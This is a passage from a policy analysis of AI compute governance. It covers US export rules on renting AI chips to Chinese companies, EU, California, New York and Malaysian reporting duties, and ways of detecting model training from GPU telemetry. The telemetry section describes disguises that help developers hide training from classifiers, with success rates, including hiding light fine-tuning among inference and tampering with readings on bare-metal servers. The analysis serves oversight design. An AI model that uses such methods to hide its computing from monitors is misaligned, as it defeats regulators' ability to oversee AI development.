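This test has no minimum size, so it can catch rentals that fall far below 12,000,000 TPP. It can also miss large ones.

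| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Over 12,000,000 TPP? | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | No (0.95 million) | Yes (60%) |
| 1,000 | 800 | Yes (12.7 million) | Yes (80%) |
| 10,000 | 800 | Yes (12.7 million) | No (8%) |

BIS's phrase "total compute" could mean capacity at one moment or use over a longer period. A Chinese company that rented 80% of a site for four months would be the primary user during those months but account for only 27% of the site's capacity over the year. An operator could calculate either percentage from its usage records, but it would need to know which one BIS wants.

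### Five countries and a monthly report

The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments under section 743.10. The reports are due by the first business day of the following month.

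Suppose a server maker delivers 512 H100 servers to an American cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia in December 2026. The report, due on 4 January 2027, might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Parties, their roles and their parents' headquarters | Server maker, exporter; Malaysian subsidiary, consignee and end user; US parent |
| Ultimate parent of the consignee and end user | American cloud company |
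| Ultimate destination | Data centre in Malaysia |
| Other end users | None |
| Classification, down to the paragraph | 4A090.a |
| Product name and SKU | Server model and catalogue code |
| TPP | 126,656 per server |
| Quantity | 512 |
| Date of each transaction | 10 December 2026 |

BIS could calculate from this that the subsidiary had received about 64.8 million TPP. The report doesn't include chip-hours or customers' bills. It is also unclear whether "end users" includes companies that rent the chips, although BIS calls renters "remote end users" in its reading of section 744.23. The exemption doesn't cover section 744.24, so the subsidiary would still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company.

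Law firms describe the rule's treatment of the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight list the country as a destination that newly requires a licence, with an exception for approved companies, while Greenberg Traurig trace its treatment to an earlier rule. BIS's *News and Updates* records that in July 2026 the Commerce Department approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence. On both firms' accounts, approved recipients can still do so.

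### 700 H100s at one site

A Chinese company rents 700 H100s at a data centre in Norway. They have an aggregate TPP of 11,082,400, so section 744.24 does not require a licence. The company could rent another 57 without crossing the threshold. If the operator replaced the H100s with 700 B200s, the total would rise to about 25.2 million and the operator would need a licence.

Whether the company meets the 50% test depends on the data centre's total capacity. If the data centre has 1,000 H100s, the company's 700 are 70% of the capacity, so under BIS's reading of section 744.23 a supplier would have needed a licence to ship chips there for the company. If the data centre has 2,000, the share is 35% and neither control applies. If it has 1,400, the company uses exactly half, which is not enough to make it the primary user.

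### Two linked sites of 400 each

The same company rents 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Sweden from one operator. Each site provides 6,332,800 TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12,665,600 TPP, and the operator needs a licence.

Software that runs one job across both sites and copies data between them would clearly link them. An ordinary internet connection and a shared billing system probably would not. The answer is less clear when the operator's network connects the sites but the customer runs a separate job at each. The definition describes the data centres rather than the jobs, which suggests that the operator should still add the two figures. If the sites belonged to different operators, neither operator might know about the other.

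### A German company with a Chinese client

In BIS's view, access is "for" a restricted company if an unrestricted customer trains a model for it, helps to train one or provides it with one. This would cover a German company that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a client in Shanghai. An ownership check would find nothing, because the German company and its owners are outside the restricted countries. The rental totals 15,832,000 TPP, enough to require a licence if the supplier or operator knows about the client.

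To find out, the operator would have to ask the German company what it is training and for whom. If the company gave a convincing false answer, the operator might not have "knowledge".

It is also unclear from the law firms' accounts of the rule whether all the chips count if only half are used for the Shanghai client's model. Those 500 chips provide 7.9 million TPP, but the German company has access to all 1,000.

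The reference to providing models could have even wider effects. If the German company trained a general-purpose model and sold it to hundreds of customers, just one in Shanghai might bring the whole rental under the rule. Data centres would then need to ask AI developers for their customer lists, which developers would be very reluctant to share. BIS could solve this in the final version by applying the rule only when restricted companies account for a minimum share of the work or sales.

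### BIS's legal authority

WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, supports every part of the rule. BIS clearly has power over the export of a chip, but it is less clear that BIS may stop a Norwegian company from selling a customer in China time on a chip the company already owns.

BIS had supported a bill that would have given it this power, the Remote Access Security Act. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. Timewell says that the bill would create a category called "remote access" alongside exports, and that the House has passed it twice but the Senate has not acted either time. The bill is not law, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

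BIS's support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacked the power, because an agency may ask for a law to remove doubt. BIS's best argument for having the power is that the rule controls the use of hardware rather than the sale of a service. This is persuasive for new shipments, because a supplier that knows how a buyer will use a chip is still exporting a chip. It is weaker when an existing data centre changes how it uses its chips, because no hardware moves, and weakest when an operator only continues a rental it began before the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would release the operator from.

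BIS may also face disagreement within the government. It announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of a split between agencies.

### Did the 2023 control always cover rental?

BIS says that section 744.23 "has never been limited" to shipments in which the restricted company receives the chips or is their direct end user. If BIS is right, some suppliers have been breaking the law since November 2023. BIS advises companies to report their own violations, while Katten suggests speaking to a lawyer first.

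The word "for" supports BIS's reading, since a server maker can ship chips to Malaysia for a company in Shanghai. That reading is also compatible with the 2009 advice, which said computing services were not subject to the EAR but did not say suppliers could freely ship chips to support those services.

But BIS gave companies good reason to think that rental was allowed. The text of the control did not mention rental, and BIS asked the public in the same proceeding how to deal with IaaS. Its May 2025 guidance treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military use and did not mention a 50% test. Wiley's lawyers concluded that before November 2026, US export controls did not prevent data centres from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries.

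BIS's case is strongest where a supplier shipped chips knowing that one Chinese company had already agreed to rent most of them. It is much weaker where a data centre bought chips for general use and found a Chinese customer later. Usage records would show only when the rental began, so an investigator would also need the dates of the rental contract and the chip order, and evidence of what the supplier knew, to tell these cases apart.

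### Data centres inside the United States

The rule does not cover chips in American data centres. National Law Review explains that nobody has exported those chips, and that the EAR defines an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 4,096 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. The same rental in Norway would be more than five times the threshold.

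There is a case for treating domestic and foreign providers differently, because the US government can demand records from a provider in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer much more easily than it can with one in Norway. But American providers still have no general duty to identify foreign customers, because the Commerce Department never finalized the rule it proposed in 2024. A Norwegian data centre that wants American chips must now investigate who owns its customers, while a provider in Virginia can rent to the same customers without checking their ownership.

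## Reports required of developers and data centres

A government can also ask AI developers and data centres for information about computing. A cloud provider can only estimate how many operations went into a customer's model. The developer knows the number but may have a reason to understate it. A data centre's operator can report the site's electricity use and perhaps its number of chips, but may not know who is using the chips.

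### The EU's two-week deadline

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". These developers must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

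The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers should usually know in advance, because they plan large training runs carefully and set computing aside beforehand, according to the Act's recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

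Suppose the developer in the 4,096-chip example switches its servers on six days late, on 26 January, and then runs them at 56% of peak. The total would pass 10^25 FLOP around 17 March, three days before the rental ends. But an engineer who saw 56% in the first week could predict this. The two-week notification period would probably start then, so the notification would be due in February.

Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notice when they commit machines to the final training run, between a few days and four weeks before it starts. Estimates made months earlier are too uncertain, and notice given after training comes too late for officials to prepare. Nobody can test the model before it is trained, so Erben and colleagues also want a fuller report after training and another when the model is final. Their scheme would not work as well for a developer that updates one model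 continuously, because there is no single point at which it commits machines to a final run.

The notification has to show that the model meets the condition. Erben and colleagues would ask for the number and type of chips, the length of training, the expected utilisation and the model's basic design. A cloud provider could confirm the number and type of chips and the length of the rental from its reservation records.

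A developer whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders can see if one they expected is missing.

Developers of smaller general-purpose models must also document the computing used in training, the training time and the energy consumed, and give this information to the authorities on request. A developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify anyone, but the Commission can still ask how it arrived at its computing figure.

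Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, because they thought 10^25 would include too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but it was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026. The 4,096-chip rental would be far below a threshold of 10^26, even at full speed.

### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and since January 2026 the law has applied to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training.

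A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself, so a company that slightly fine-tunes someone else's 10^26 model seems to fall outside the law. Under the European Commission's counting method, however, a developer that builds on an existing model adds the computing used to make that model to its own total.

Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, including details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Those with revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these larger developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.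 All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

None of these reports has to state how much computing the developer used. The 10^26 threshold determines who must report, and each developer calculates its own total. If a developer wrongly decides it is below the threshold, California may receive nothing from it to compare with a provider's records.

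By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, says developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents. The largest developers will renew their disclosure statements every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

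An earlier version of the New York law applied only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Dropping that condition makes the law easier to apply and keeps its coverage from shrinking as prices fall. At $2 per chip-hour, reaching 10^26 operations on H100s costs about $140 million. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year. At that rate, the same training would cost less than $100 million within two years, and the earlier version would no longer cover it.

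### The American reports that ended in 2025

President Biden's 2023 order required reports from developers of very large models and from companies with very large computing clusters. Companies had to report the location and size of any cluster with a peak of more than 10^20 operations per second. This requirement would have covered companies that train on their own chips, such as Google and Meta.

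A cluster just over that size could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. Officials could therefore have learned from the cluster reports who was able to train a model above the order's other threshold, but not whether anyone had done so.

In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting both kinds of report through a quarterly survey. It had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order the survey was meant to carry out.

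### Malaysia's planned disclosures

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is.

The law does not yet require data centres to disclose their GPUs. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari later said that the disclosures would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls.

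Malaysia currently requires no licence to import chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* also reports that data centres don't have to name their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

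Officials could use import figures to look for missing chips. Suppose a site has imported 10,000 H100s and nobody has applied to export any. At the earlier ratios of power to chips, the H100s should draw between 11 and 19 megawatts in normal use. If the site draws only 3 megawatts, officials have good reason to visit. The chips may have left the country illegally, or they may still be in boxes, waiting to be installed.

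Tom's Hardware argued that it is "virtually impossible" to determine the number of chips from power use alone, and noted that Johari had not said whether sites would have to report models and serial numbers. Even an accurate count can mislead if the chip model is unknown. Five hundred H100s have an aggregate TPP of 7.9 million, which is below the US threshold for remote access by Chinese companies, but 500 B300s have 27 million, more than twice the threshold. Chips outside US controls would make it even harder to compare power use with the chip count, because they would use electricity without being counted.

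Officials would also need the meter reading rather than the electricity bill, because the bill may not reflect how much power a data centre used. Malaysia, for example, plans to charge data centres for power they reserve but don't use, so a site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for 100.

Colocation landlords could report very little about who uses the chips they house. One such landlord is YTL Power, whose site in Johor reportedly housed Megaspeed's chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told reporters that most operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He wants a secure reporting channel that protects commercial information. Such a channel would deal with confidentiality, but a landlord still couldn't report what its tenant hasn't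 told it. The government would have to require the tenant that rents out the chips to name its customers.

### Energy reports in the EU

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT equipment to report their energy use each year. That threshold is low for AI, since a few hundred H100s would meet it. But the reports are meant to show how efficiently a site uses energy, and they give yearly totals for all of the site's users combined.

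The 4,096-chip rental would use roughly 6.5 to 11 gigawatt-hours in 60 days. At a site that draws 50 megawatts all year, this would be between 1.5% and 2.6% of the reported total. Because that is too little to stand out from ordinary changes in demand, the reports could help officials find large sites but not large customers.

### The duties compared

The table includes the American drafts and the revoked order because they would have supplied figures that no current duty in the table does.

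| Rule and status | Who reports | On what | Quantity | To whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developer | Its own model | Training operations, if above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Once, within two weeks |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer | Its own models and their risks | None; 10^26 operations determines who reports | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | At each release, after incidents, and about every three months |
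| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Itself, its models and their risks | 10^26 operations determines who reports | New York State and the public | Disclosure statement every two years; incidents as they happen |
| US export rule, section 743.10 (in force) | Chip supplier | Shipments to US-owned recipients in five countries | Number of items and TPP | BIS | Monthly |
| EU energy rules (in force) | Data centre | Its own site | Energy used | European database | Yearly |
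| Malaysia's plan (not yet law) | Data centre | Its own site | Controlled GPUs imported and electricity used | Malaysian government | Not announced |
| US cluster reports (order revoked) | Cluster owner | Its own cluster | Peak operations per second, if above 10^20 | Commerce Department | Quarterly, under the 2024 proposal |
| US draft for cloud providers (never final) | Cloud provider | Foreign customer's training run | Estimated operations | Commerce Department | Within 15 days |

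None of the duties in force in this table requires a cloud provider to report how much computing a customer has used. The EU can require a developer to provide its own figure. The cloud provider has records that would help to check that figure, but it doesn't have to send them.

### Can separate reports check one another?

Supporters of reporting duties hope that a false report will conflict with somebody else's. For this to work, the reports must cover the same computing, come from independent sources and reach the same authority.

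Comparing a developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates is easy and will expose careless mistakes. It is a weak check on fraud, because the developer supplies both figures and can make them agree.

Reported energy use may often not be an independent check on the amount of computing a developer reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, Annex XI of the AI Act lets a developer that doesn't know its model's energy use estimate it from the amount of computing. If the developer understated the computing, the energy estimate would also be too low, and the two figures would match. An official should therefore ask whether the developer measured the energy or calculated it.

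An independent cloud provider's records are better evidence, but the Commission may have trouble getting them. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand data from cloud providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help.

One proposal is a voluntary arrangement in which a developer asks its cloud provider for records to prove its own computing figure. This would help an honest developer whose figure looks suspicious, but a dishonest one could decline to take part, or could send records from one provider without mentioning another.

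### A developer that declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose the developer in the 4,096-chip example documents a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and doesn't notify the Commission. Officials ask for evidence, and the provider supplies the invoice with the developer's consent. At 50% utilisation over all 60 days, the rental allows 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 31% more than the developer declared and just over the threshold. Several explanations fit the invoice:

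| Explanation | What happened | Model over 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower utilisation | The chips averaged 38% of peak for 60 days | No |
| Late start | The chips averaged 42% of peak for 54 days | No |
| Other work | The chips averaged 50%, but 24% of the operations went to other jobs | No |
| False declaration | The chips averaged 50%, and all the work went into the model | Yes |
| Second provider | The model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP here and 2.5 × 10^24 elsewhere | Yes |

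The officials could conclude that the declaration is plausible, because it implies a utilisation within or close to the range Meta reported for Llama 3.1. They could also conclude that the rental was large enough to cross the threshold, since the chips could perform up to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed with 16-bit numbers.

They could not conclude that the developer lied. Erben and colleagues would treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, and note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Here the estimates differ by a factor of 1.3. The developer might have made an honest mistake, because the Commission's 30% margin around 8 × 10^24 extends to 1.04 × 10^25.

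A tenfold difference could not appear in this case, because the records would have to allow for 8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times what the chips could do at full speed. The test can expose a developer that hides most of a huge training run, but it can miss one that is slightly over the threshold and needs to hide only a small part of its computing to appear below it.

Hourly billing lines would narrow the possibilities by showing whether the servers started six days late. If they did, the developer would have needed an average of 53% over the remaining 54 days to cross the threshold on this cluster. That is high, but *Deep Ignorance* reports 56%.

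The officials would then have to ask the developer for its training logs, which should show how many tokens the model was trained on. A developer could falsify that number, but it would also have to make the number match its data files, its saved copies of the model and what its engineers remember.

Provider records are more decisive when a developer declares more computing than its rented chips could have performed. If the developer had rented only 1,000 H100s for the 60 days, those chips could have performed at most 5.1 × 10^24 16-bit operations. A declaration of 8 × 10^24 for 16-bit training would then mean that the developer had also used other chips, and officials could ask where those were.

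### Models that nobody declares

If a developer reports nothing, officials have no figure to check. They could instead list the companies that have enough computing to train a large model and ask those that have not notified the Commission whether they have trained one. Erben and colleagues suggest building the list from cloud providers' customer records, chip sales and public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. A company on the list may have used its chips for something else, so being listed is enough to justify questioning the company but not penalising it.

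Officials could also estimate how much computation was used to train a model from its performance. More training computation tends to make a language model better at predicting text, which tends to raise its average score across many tests. If a model scores far better than expected for the computation its developer declared, it may have been trained with more. This method needs no access to the hardware, but it could cast suspicion on a developer that had found a more efficient way to train or had distilled a larger model.

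Employees may be the best source about a training run that a company has deliberately concealed, since they can know which jobs ran on which provider's chips. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. Erben and colleagues would also let employees of cloud providers report anonymously. Officials could learn from an employee's report which provider, account and dates to ask about, then use the billing records to confirm whether the machines were there.

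## Telling training from other work by its measurements

The EU's notification rule and the reports in the 2024 US draft both concern model training. A customer that uses the same chips to answer users' questions or forecast the weather has nothing to report under either. To apply or check such a rule, a provider has to judge what kind of computing a customer is doing, normally without reading its code or data. Researchers call this workload classification.

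Heim and colleagues suggested identifying training in two steps. The provider would first separate AI work from graphics and scientific computing, which can run on the same chips. It would then work out whether the AI work was a design experiment, training, later refinement or everyday use.

### How training looks from outside

When a model answers a question, the chips run the input through the model to produce an output, which is called a "forward pass". Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips calculate how each parameter contributed to the model's error, and an optimizer update, in which they adjust the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass alone.

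A provider can't use that ratio directly, because it doesn't know how much text the customer processed. A chip that only reads text does as much arithmetic as one that trains on a third as much. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) examined 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 35% of them, the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic was within the range typical of training. The way measurements change over time is more informative than that balance.

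When thousands of chips train one model, they work on different parts of the data and must combine their results before starting the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which power is high while the chips calculate and drops while they exchange results. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) shows this cycle in measurements from eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model. The servers' power dropped together at regular intervals. The length of the cycle depends on the model, the hardware and how the developer divides the work, so a provider can't look for one particular length.

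According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power use of the largest training clusters may fall by 80–95% in a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data centre's total power changes over minutes or hours, because it runs millions of small jobs that start at different times.

Serving a finished model requires less coordination than training one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inference can run efficiently on groups of a few dozen to a few hundred chips, with little traffic between groups. Activity also tends to follow demand, which falls when users are asleep.

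Scientific simulations can look more like training. A climate model may keep many chips busy for days and make them exchange results at every step. Ansari warns that power readings alone can't distinguish simulations from training.

| Measurement | Training a large model | Serving a finished model | Scientific simulation | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Thousands on one job for weeks | Many small groups | Sometimes thousands | A popular service can be just as large in total |
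| Chip activity | Fairly constant from step to step | Rises and falls with demand | Often steady | Inference on a stored batch of documents is steady too |
| Power | Regular drops across the cluster | Less regular | Can also be regular | Operators may smooth out the drops |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy at each step | Light between groups | Often heavy | Newer training methods need less of it |
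| Internet traffic | Little | Questions and answers | Little | A company may use a model only internally |
| Number format | Usually 16-bit or shorter | Usually 16-bit or shorter | Often longer | It doesn't separate training from inference |

Training can also lose its usual power pattern when nobody is trying to hide it. Operators want to remove the power swings because they can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that draws extra power to even out the load, which completely removed the swings on a very large training cluster. A provider that relied on power readings would then lose its clearest sign of training, although the traffic between servers would remain.

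Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to identify. In the earlier example, 3,072 of a customer's 4,096 chips only generated rollouts, which is inference. A classifier applied to each chip separately would probably label three quarters of the cluster as inference, even though all of it was being used to train a model.

### The June 2026 study

Rahman and Tajdari studied how well a provider could recognise training from readings that Nvidia chips already supply. They recorded nine of these readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the rest of the server. Collecting these doesn't noticeably slow the chip. Profiling tools give more detail, but Rahman and Tajdari cite one that adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time.

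The researchers used nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, in machines with up to eight chips. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling. The researchers disguised the work in 421 of the training runs.

They divided the recordings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. They used these to train a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a window shows training. On runs it had not been trained on, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows.

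The classifier also worked on chips missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine GPU models in turn and tested on it, and accuracy on undisguised work was above 99% every time. A classifier built from a single GPU model did much worse, with accuracy often below 50% when they built it on a consumer chip and tested it on a data-centre chip. A provider would therefore need examples from a range of hardware.

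### Disguised training

In each of the study's five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to hide training, tested the existing classifier on them, and retrained it with the new examples. They developed 20 families of disguise in all. Some changed how heavily the chip was used or how much memory the work took. Others imitated different kinds of computing, mixed training with inference, or spread the work over several chips. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings.

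A classifier trained only on undisguised work did badly against many of these disguises, and it missed one of them every time. After retraining on examples of a disguise, it detected every instance of that disguise. A real provider would also face disguises it had no examples of, so Rahman and Tajdari left out each family of disguises in turn, trained the classifier on the others, and tested it on the missing one.

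| Disguises missing from the training data | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Average of the 18 families that used no inside knowledge | 95.2% |
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| The four families that used several chips | 99.6–100% |
| Hardest family without inside knowledge | 59.1% |
| Hardest family with inside knowledge | 42.6% |

The averages overstate how well the classifier would do against an evader, who would look for the disguise that works best instead of picking one at random. The 42.6% result comes from a family of disguises in which the customer adjusts only a small part of an existing model and hides this among a lot of inference. Such light fine-tuning would rarely come near 10^25 operations, so the result is less of a concern for large models, but it could matter a great deal under a rule meant to stop people from modifying a dangerous model.

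For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded five seconds at a time, at ten million readings a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, because the chip's power dips briefly while it mostly moves data to and from memory.

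Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each time with a classifier that had examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which again mixed light fine-tuning with inference. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. But they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result is weak evidence about untested disguises.

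They also measured how much efficiency a developer loses by hiding training, about which earlier proposals for oversight offered only guesses. On the four AI models for which they give figures, the disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. With the same losses, the 4,096-chip rental would take between 83 and 195 days instead of 60. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would rise from $11.8 million to between $16.4 million and $38.4 million. A company racing its competitors might mind the delay even more than the expense. But the measurements come from a single chip, and the loss on a large cluster could be quite different. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an evader could hide differences in chip activity for roughly 20% more, which a government could easily afford.

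### Does the study answer the April 2026 taxonomy?

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that the accuracy of classifiers under deliberate evasion "has not been systematically tested". He rated workload classification as ready for use where customers cooperate, but still needing engineering work where they don't. For cooperative settings he cited 95% accuracy in "identifying AI training". Heim and colleagues, his source for that figure, describe the result more cautiously, as distinguishing AI workloads across ten types of model, so it may not show how well a classifier separates training from inference.

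The June study is a systematic test, so Ansari's statement is out of date. His rating still seems right, because the test was a long way from the conditions in which a provider would use a classifier:

- **Scale:** No run used more than eight chips or more than one machine. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger training runs to be easier to recognise because they involve more communication, but they have not tested this.
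- **Hardware:** All the chips were Nvidia's. Google's and Amazon's own AI chips supply different readings.
- **Ordinary customers:** The data included no service answering many users at once and little of the routine data processing that fills real data centres. The kinds of training listed do not include reinforcement learning.
- **Evaders:** The disguises used a standard AI programming framework. A skilled developer could also rewrite the low-level code that runs on the chip.

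The study also assumed that the readings were genuine, which is reasonable for an ordinary virtual server, where the provider's software collects them. On a bare-metal server, or a virtual one whose customer controls the chips directly, the readings may come from software that the customer can change. A company that trains on its own chips could change its software in the same way. Rahman and Tajdari would address this with chips that protect and sign their own readings, which would make the scheme depend on new security hardware.

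Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids the customer's software, but somebody would have to install one on each monitored chip and guard it against tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another approach for cases where officials can trust neither the server nor the chip's counters. This approach runs small tasks on the chip and infers from delays in timing and memory access whether the chip is busy with something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a more intrusive check, in which devices on the network record random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips. Inspectors would compare the samples with the code the developer declared.

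### False alarms

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if very few customers are doing what it is meant to detect. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of reportable cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others. A provider runs it on 100,000 customer-months (one customer's use in one month), of which 50 are reportable. The provider then runs it on only the 1,000 largest, which include all 50.

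| | All customers | Large customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-months tested | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Reportable | 50 | 50 |
| True alarms (95% of reportable) | about 48 | about 48 |
| False alarms (2% of the rest) | 1,999 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 2.3% | 71% |

The test is equally good in both columns. When applied to all customers, it is right 98% of the time, but about 42 of every 43 alarms are false. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because a test that never flagged anyone would be right 99.95% of the time. To get as many true alarms as false ones without considering size, the provider would need a test that wrongly flagged only about one customer-month in 2,100.

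At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the same 100,000 customer-months would produce about 49 true alarms and 3,058 false ones. They report that 97% of the windows their classifier flagged were training, but more than half of their runs were training, a mix that few clouds would have.

Their rates also apply to 30-second windows, and a month has 86,400 of those. If the errors were spread evenly, an honest customer with one chip would set off about 2,600 false alarms a month, and the provider could act only when most of a customer's windows looked like training. But errors probably aren't spread evenly, since a service that resembles training today will probably resemble it tomorrow. The study doesn't give an error rate for a whole customer over a month, which is the figure a provider would need.

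The error rate for power readings alone is even less certain. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power-based detection gives false alarms. The June study doesn't provide that rate either, because its 3.06% figure depends on all nine readings together.

### Checking size first

In the example, limiting the test to large customers removed 99% of the false alarms and none of the true ones. The provider can do this with its billing records alone. If a customer's chips could not have performed 10^25 operations even at full speed, the provider does not need to classify the work.

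Size also matters because many small customers train models, and a better classifier could not separate their work from reportable training. A classifier that flagged a student's weekend project as training would be correct, but the project would not be reportable. Only the amount of computing distinguishes it from the cases a regulator cares about.

The classifier is still useful after the size check, because a large customer may be running a chatbot for millions of users rather than training a model. In the example, the size check alone would leave the provider with 1,000 customer-months to investigate. The classifier reduces these to 67, few enough for the provider to contact each customer.

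The real gain could be smaller. Large customers who aren't training may be harder to tell from trainers than small customers are, because they also keep thousands of chips busy. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 2%, it would produce 95 false alarms, and only a third of all alarms would be true. The size check would also miss any developer whose usage at that provider looked small, and detecting a training run split among providers depends on each provider classifying its part correctly.

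Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each alarm led to a report to a regulator. They suggested comparing the classifier's results with customers' declarations and following up when the result was uncertain. An alarm would then lead first to a question, which a customer with a busy chatbot could answer easily, for example by showing that its chips' activity rose and fell with the number of users.

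The provider can also adjust how much evidence the classifier needs before it raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to want every training run caught, even if that means more false alarms, while providers would prefer not to bother legitimate customers. If a law left this setting to providers, they would have a commercial reason to choose one that missed more training.

### What telemetry reveals about a business

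Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as preserving privacy because it doesn't read the model, the training data or the settings of the training run. This is a fair claim about the customer's files, but a competitor with a few months of the method's readings could still learn when the customer started a large training run, how often the run failed, how efficiently the customer used its chips, and whether its product was gaining users.

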